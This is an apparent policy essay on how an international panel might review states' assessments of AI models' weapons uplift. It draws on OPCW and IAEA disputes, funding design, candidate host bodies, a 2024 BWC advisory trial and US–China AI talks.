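Secrecy also lets whoever leaks a document choose which part the public sees. In 2018 the OPCW was examining the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Russia had secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's report on the samples (Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*). Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov announced that the laboratory had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and suggested that it, rather than the nerve agent Britain had named, had poisoned the Skripals. The laboratory had found BZ, but in a control sample the OPCW had included to check the laboratory's work.

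The OPCW could answer only by disclosing the control sample, which it did within days. An AI panel that plants errors in assessments to test its reviewers would be vulnerable to the same tactic, because a government could leak a planted error and present it as a genuine mistake. The panel could give an outside body a sealed list of the planted errors before each round, and open it if a leak made this necessary.

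### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's safeguards inspections have drawn criticism from opposite sides. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it argued that the agreement provided for too little inspection (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In 2025, Iran accused the IAEA of bias against it.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, after a report by Director-General Rafael Grossi on undeclared nuclear material and sites. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran accused Grossi of supplying the pretext. Grossi answered that the decision to attack was political, and that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran suspended cooperation in early July and the inspectors left. A deal in September to resume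 inspections broke down within months.

Grossi's answer was consistent with the report, since a state can fail to account for nuclear material without building a bomb. But he gave it most prominently after the attack had begun. An AI panel could face a similar problem if it found that a state's tests did not support the state's claim that a model gave little uplift. A rival might announce that international experts had caught the state hiding a weapon. The panel should therefore state in each opinion what the finding does not imply, before anyone has a reason to misuse it.

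Iran did not get the IAEA to withdraw its finding, but it shut the inspectors out despite a binding legal duty to admit them. A state that had joined an AI panel voluntarily could shut inspectors out without breaking any law.

### Money and membership

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention and the UN's climate science panel. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect the same month. A country that leaves such a system withdraws its funding and nominated experts. It also stops supplying material to review. Once the United States is outside the convention, for example, it will have no duty to submit an emissions inventory.

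The climate reviews can continue without the United States because most of the world's emissions come from other countries. An American departure would do more damage to an AI panel. American institutions produce more than half of the world's notable AI models, by the UN panel's count, so reviewers could lose the best evidence on those models.

A panel's funding is easier to protect. If a panel costs $10 million a year and one government pays 40% of that, the government can close the panel by threatening to leave. If no member may pay more than 15%, and all members pay three years in advance, the panel would lose at most $1.5 million a year if its largest funder left, and only after the prepaid period ended. Private donors could fill a gap, as Bloomberg Philanthropies offered to do in 2025 for the American share of the UN climate convention's budget. A weapons panel would need to check whether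 such a donor had investments in AI companies.

### Telling fair criticism from bad faith

Panels also attract criticism that they ought to act on. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He points out that elsewhere in the same report, the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Salvaggio accuses the panel of playing politics, an accusation a hostile government might also make, but readers can check his argument by comparing the panel's definition with the earlier ones from the OECD and the EU.

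Supportive governments can also make useful criticisms. Britain voted for the panel in February, and in the same debate urged its members to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues complained that readers could not see how far the members disagreed, a problem Britain had anticipated.

One sign of a critic's bad faith is refusing to help settle the question. Russia and Syria said that the Douma attack was staged, then declined to cooperate with the team testing that claim. Another sign is dropping a claim when it fails and immediately making a different one. But neither sign proves that an objection is wrong. Russia had an obvious interest in protecting Syria, but the question about the toxicologists still deserved an answer.

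A panel should consider a critic's motives when deciding how far to trust documents the critic supplies, but not when deciding whether to answer a specific objection. It could promise a written reply within 30 days to any objection that identifies a particular error. A hostile government might then send hundreds of objections, so the panel would need a limit, perhaps ten for each review.

### Which defences survive secrecy

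The table compares the main defences and how well each would work if the panel could not publish its evidence.

| Defence | What it helps against | If the evidence must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | Claims that the panel made up its rules to suit the result | Works, but outsiders cannot see whether the panel followed them |
| Recorded dissent | Claims that leaders suppressed disagreement | The panel can publish the number of dissenters and the subject, but not always their reasons |
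| Outside replication | Disputes about the evidence itself | Mostly fails, unless a second team has clearance |
| Assured funding | Threats to withhold money | Works fully |
| Fixed terms and a hearing before dismissal | Pressure on the panel's leader | Works, if the hearing can see secret evidence |

Secrecy hinders replication most. Outsiders could form their own view of Douma partly because photographs of the cylinders were public, but nobody outside the panel could do the same with transcripts in which a model explains how to handle a pathogen. A second group of reviewers with clearance could read the same files without knowing what the first had concluded, just as the OPCW sends real samples to two laboratories. This would reassure allies more than a rival state, which would probably have no cleared reviewer in either group.

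Recording dissent is useful even under secrecy, because publishing the number of dissenters limits what a leak can achieve. Dissent is common even when a panel's opinion is sound. If each of eight reviewers independently has a 10% chance of disagreeing with a sound opinion, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one will dissent.

If a panel of eight reviewers publishes no count of dissenters and the public learns from a leak only that at least one disagreed, the chance that the panel's opinion is unsound rises from 10% to about 16%. If the panel has announced that exactly one disagreed, the chance falls to about 1%, because an unsound opinion would usually have drawn more dissent. These figures are invented, and the count would be less informative if the reviewers shared a blind spot. But when a panel hides its disagreements, a single dissenter can look like evidence of a cover-up.

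Reviewers who disagree with a panel's findings also need someone to take their objections to. Whelan went to the press and the public after he had failed to get a meeting with the Director-General. The official who controlled access to the Director-General had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria. A review panel could appoint an independent ombudsman with full security clearance, no power over the reviewers' careers and no ties to the states under review. The ombudsman could read the secret file and publish only whether the panel had considered the objection properly.

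## Which international body could host the review

A panel needs an organisation to pay its reviewers, guard secret files and answer for its conduct. States could give this job to an existing body or create a new one. In 2023, researchers designed several international AI bodies, mainly to help regulate AI companies. Parts of those designs would suit a review panel.

### Certifying states instead of companies

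In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states. Each state would regulate its own AI companies, and the organization would check that the state had adopted agreed minimum standards and could enforce them. They call this jurisdictional certification because a certificate covers a state's whole regulatory system rather than a particular company or model.

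The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits states, and ships from a state that does badly may be unable to enter foreign ports.

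For AI, certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. If a country's institute stopped testing models for weapons uplift and the country lost its certificate, its software companies would lose foreign customers and have a reason to press their government to resume testing. Banks put this kind of pressure on countries on the FATF's grey list, but an AI rating without trade restrictions would lack it.

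Trager and colleagues also suggest that states be required to write these trade restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. Punishing a country usually harms the countries that do it as well, so each may wait for the others to act. If the restrictions are already law, they apply automatically, and a government has to make a political effort to lift them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system could collapse if a few large markets left.

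In practice, few countries would ban American AI products because American testing was poor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify national regulation, with advanced chips available only to certified states. Restricting chips could influence a country that buys them abroad, but it would also put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them. China already faces American limits on chip purchases, so the threat of further limits would have less effect there.

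A certificate would also not replace a review panel's opinions on individual assessments, though these could be part of the evidence for certification.

### Four institutions for four jobs

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work among four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is.
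- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states to meet them and perhaps check that they did.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would carry out research on making AI safer.

A review panel would rely on the judgement of scientists, as the commission would, and examine what particular states had done, as the governance organisation would. The UN has since created something close to the commission, but no one has created the governance organisation.

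Ho and colleagues warn that the commission could become politicised and that little research existed for it to draw on. They also warn that the governance organisation would set standards slowly while AI changed quickly, and that states might not join. They suggest that a small group of states could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that bringing in other countries later may be harder. A group that begins without China would face this problem, since China would be joining a body whose rules its rivals had written.

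### An "IAEA for AI"

Several researchers and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for an AI agency. Wasil points out that the IAEA is one of the few international organisations that check whether states keep their promises. It employs scientists from many countries, and governments have used its technical briefings in disputes such as the one over Iran's nuclear programme. Its centre for spreading information quickly in a nuclear emergency could also be a useful model for AI incidents.

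Trager and colleagues give several reasons why the IAEA model fits AI poorly. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, inspections verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would most need to examine the states with the most advanced models, the equivalent of the nuclear powers. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are slow and political. Governments also led the early development of nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI development.

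The record on chemical weapons supports the objection about politics. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria helped block stronger action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of those allegations. He adds that the IAEA was easier to create because the bombing of Japan had shown what nuclear weapons could do. Experts still disagree about when, or whether, AI will cause a comparable disaster.

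These objections apply mostly to inspection and enforcement, which a review panel would not do. The IAEA's peer review missions are a better precedent, and they don't involve the Security Council. But the panel should copy how the IAEA handles intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider information from national intelligence services. According to Trager and colleagues, it limited access to a few staff, made them sign secrecy agreements and let states brief the Director General privately. A state could explain the threat data behind its choice of tests in a similar private briefing. The panel should then say in its opinion which parts only some members could check.

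### What a host would need

A host needs a legal mandate from states to review this subject, staff who understand AI testing, and a secure way to hold secrets. Its members should include the United States and China. It has to start work and complete each review quickly, because a new model may replace the one under review within months. It should also cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, since governments often test the same model for several of them.

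The table gives a judgement of nine candidates. The starting times are rough guesses and assume that the members want the review to happen.

| Candidate | Mandate | Technical staff | Secrets | US and China | Time to start | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI panel | Summarises research on non-military AI | AI experts, few who test for uplift | Designed for published work | China in favour, US opposed | Over a year | None now, all with a new mandate |
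| OPCW | Chemical weapons treaty | Chemists, little AI testing | Strong | Both | One to two years | Chemical, including some toxins |
| IAEA | Nuclear safety, security and safeguards | Nuclear specialists, little AI testing | Strong | Both | One to two years | Nuclear and radiological |
| Science body for the biological treaty | Still under negotiation | Would have to recruit | Would have to build a system | Both belong to the treaty | Several years | Biological, including toxins |
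| Network of AI institutes | Voluntary cooperation | The strongest on AI testing | Depends on each member | US only | Months | Whatever members test |
| OECD | Economic and technology policy | Policy staff, few testers | Little experience with weapons | US only | About a year | All, if members agree |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Would depend on its charter | Would have to recruit | Would have to build a system | China, with the US unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
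| US–China channel | Political agreement | Each side's own testers | Each side keeps its own | Both, and nobody else | Months | Whatever both accept |
| New agency | Whatever states agree | Would have to recruit | Could copy the OPCW | Both needed, the US unlikely now | Several years | All |

None of the nine bodies meets every requirement. The OPCW and the IAEA are the best at protecting secrets and already include both major powers. Each knows one kind of weapon well, but neither has many people who could tell whether an institute had elicited a model's abilities properly. The OPCW is further ahead because its working group has already studied AI. It could probably start by reviewing assessments of chemical uplift for states that request it, just as the IAEA reviews nuclear safety at states' request.

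The members of the network of AI institutes understand AI testing better than any treaty body does, but they also write many of the assessments that a panel would review. If the British and Japanese institutes reviewed each other every year, both might become lenient. Trager and colleagues note that a permanent secretariat independent of the member states seems to make an international organisation more credible and effective. The network would need such a secretariat before it could host reviews.

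The UN panel has the broadest political support of the AI bodies. The General Assembly could widen the panel's mandate to cover weapons even without American consent, but that would not give the panel access to American test records.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and offered Shanghai as its base. Chinese leaders have mostly presented their AI diplomacy as a way to share technology with developing countries. That work is useful, but it needs very different staff from weapons testing. The United States is unlikely to show its test records to an organisation based in Shanghai, and China would be unlikely to show its own to one led from Washington.

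The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does not include China. But it houses the Financial Action Task Force, a separate body whose members include both China and the United States. A review panel could work the same way, with its own members and rules, while the OECD supplies offices and administration.

A new agency could in principle meet every requirement, but it could take years to set up. The IAEA started in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, even though the major powers broadly wanted one. States could save time by avoiding a treaty. Trager and colleagues point out that the organisation that coordinates internet domain names and the one that publishes most international industrial standards both began without treaties. The FATF did too, and it published its first recommendations within a year of its creation.

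### The trial in Trieste

Biology is the hardest field to find a host for. The Biological Weapons Convention has no counterpart to the OPCW, and attempts to negotiate a verification system have failed. The convention's members have discussed creating a science advisory body, and in 2024 a group of scientists tried out how one might work.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 scientific and medical academies, describes its trial of a two-stage advisory process in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. In this design, a meeting open to experts from every member state gathers information on a subject, and a smaller group of experts then examines it further. The trial considered what AI could mean for biological security and international cooperation. The organisers simulated the first stage online in November 2023 and the second in Trieste,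 Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. They invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, along with 20 online observers.

The participants singled out AI tools that design proteins as an immediate concern, because someone might use them to design toxins. They stressed that AI produces only digital output, and that making a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They suggested that a temporary working group could study protein design in more depth and the advisory body could write an introduction to AI for the convention's members.

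A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran was one of the rapporteurs, and one from an American national laboratory was science adviser. The trial is therefore good evidence that experts from hostile states can discuss AI and biology and endorse a common report, but weak evidence that they could review a national assessment. The organisers chose the participants, and the rules kept speakers' names private. The group informally endorsed the report but did not attempt any recommendations, and nobody had to tell a government that its tests were poor.

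The trial also raises the question of whether both stages are needed. The smaller group raised many of the same points as the online meeting three months earlier. This may simply mean that both groups found the important issues, but a panel with a few weeks to review an assessment probably doesn't have time for a preliminary meeting open to every state.

States were still considering the advisory body when the trial took place, and there seems to be no public record that they have since agreed to create it. Even if they created it soon, its first task would be to advise on science, as the OPCW's board does. States would have to make a further decision before it could review their AI tests, and governments that have resisted verification for decades would probably see such reviews as a form of verification.

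### What the United States and China have said

The American government prefers to deal with China directly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments discussed a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something closer to exporting American practice than to mutual review. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into this work and "then roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

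In September the United States and China set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions reviewing each other's tests.

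Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be progress, but a country can explain how it tests models in general without showing how it tested any one of them. An American official might tell a Chinese counterpart that the United States uses fine-tuning to remove refusals, without saying how long a team spent fine-tuning a particular model or what it found.

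Nine days later, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. The Daily Jagran (2026) contrasts this with Xi Jinping's description of AI development as a "symphony of international cooperation". China has also supported a role for the UN. It voted for the UN's AI panel in February, and in its 2023 initiative on AI governance it backed talks within the UN on creating an international AI institution. China gives up little by supporting such an institution while the United States opposes it, so this support is not strong evidence that China would open its own test records.

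After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he later announced that they had agreed on some joint guardrails (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. A review panel could not work under an unwritten agreement, because its reviewers would need written rules on what they may see and whom they may tell.

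The incident channel would also need domestic systems that both countries may still lack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He thought technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutes, and that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

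The channel is still the most likely place for the two countries to begin. A modest first step would be for American and Chinese testers to run the same harmless proficiency test on a model that anyone can download, then compare their results and logs. Without revealing how dangerous its own best models are, each side would learn whether the other's testers can find a hidden ability. Both governments would also get some practice reading a rival's test records before they argued about anything important.

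### One host or several

States could divide the reviews by type of weapon. The OPCW would review findings on chemical uplift, the IAEA would review nuclear findings, and a new science body would review biological findings. This approach would mostly use existing experts and security systems, and each body could begin when its members were ready. It would leave out cyber weapons, because no treaty bans them and no international body inspects for them. Some responsibilities would also overlap. For example, the toxin ricin falls under both the chemical and the biological treaties, so two bodies might give different opinions on the same test.

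The larger problem with using a separate host for each weapon is that much of the work, such as checking the model version and the elicitation, would be repeated. Suppose these shared questions take 20 weeks of expert work for one model, and the questions specific to each weapon take another 12. A single host would need 68 weeks to cover all four weapons (20 + 4 × 12). Four hosts would need 128 (4 × 32), and the state would have to answer the same questions four times. Experts who understand elicitation are scarce, so this duplication would matter more than the cost of the extra offices.

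A single host, however, makes it easier to stop all the reviews. If a hostile government has a 10% chance of paralysing any one host in a given year, that is also the chance that it stops every review under a single host. With four hosts that fail independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one stops (1 − 0.9⁴), but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four do. The real advantage of four hosts would be smaller, because the government could attack them all at once. These figures, like the weeks of work, are invented.

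A mixed arrangement looks best. One small organisation would employ the specialists in AI testing and statistics, run the secure reading rooms and write a single opinion on each assessment. It would borrow chemists from the OPCW's pool of experts and nuclear specialists from the IAEA's, and recruit biologists and cyber specialists itself. States could create it without a treaty, as they did with the FATF, and house it at the OECD. The institutes in the existing network could lend it staff, as long as nobody reviewed their own country's work. Membership should be open to China from the start, and Chinese officials should help write the rules.

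The United States might well refuse to join under its present government. The organisation could still review British, Japanese or EU assessments of American models, since those assessments belong to the governments that wrote them. It would need the developers' consent to see anything they had supplied in confidence, but a company that wanted to sell its model in those countries would have some reason to consent.
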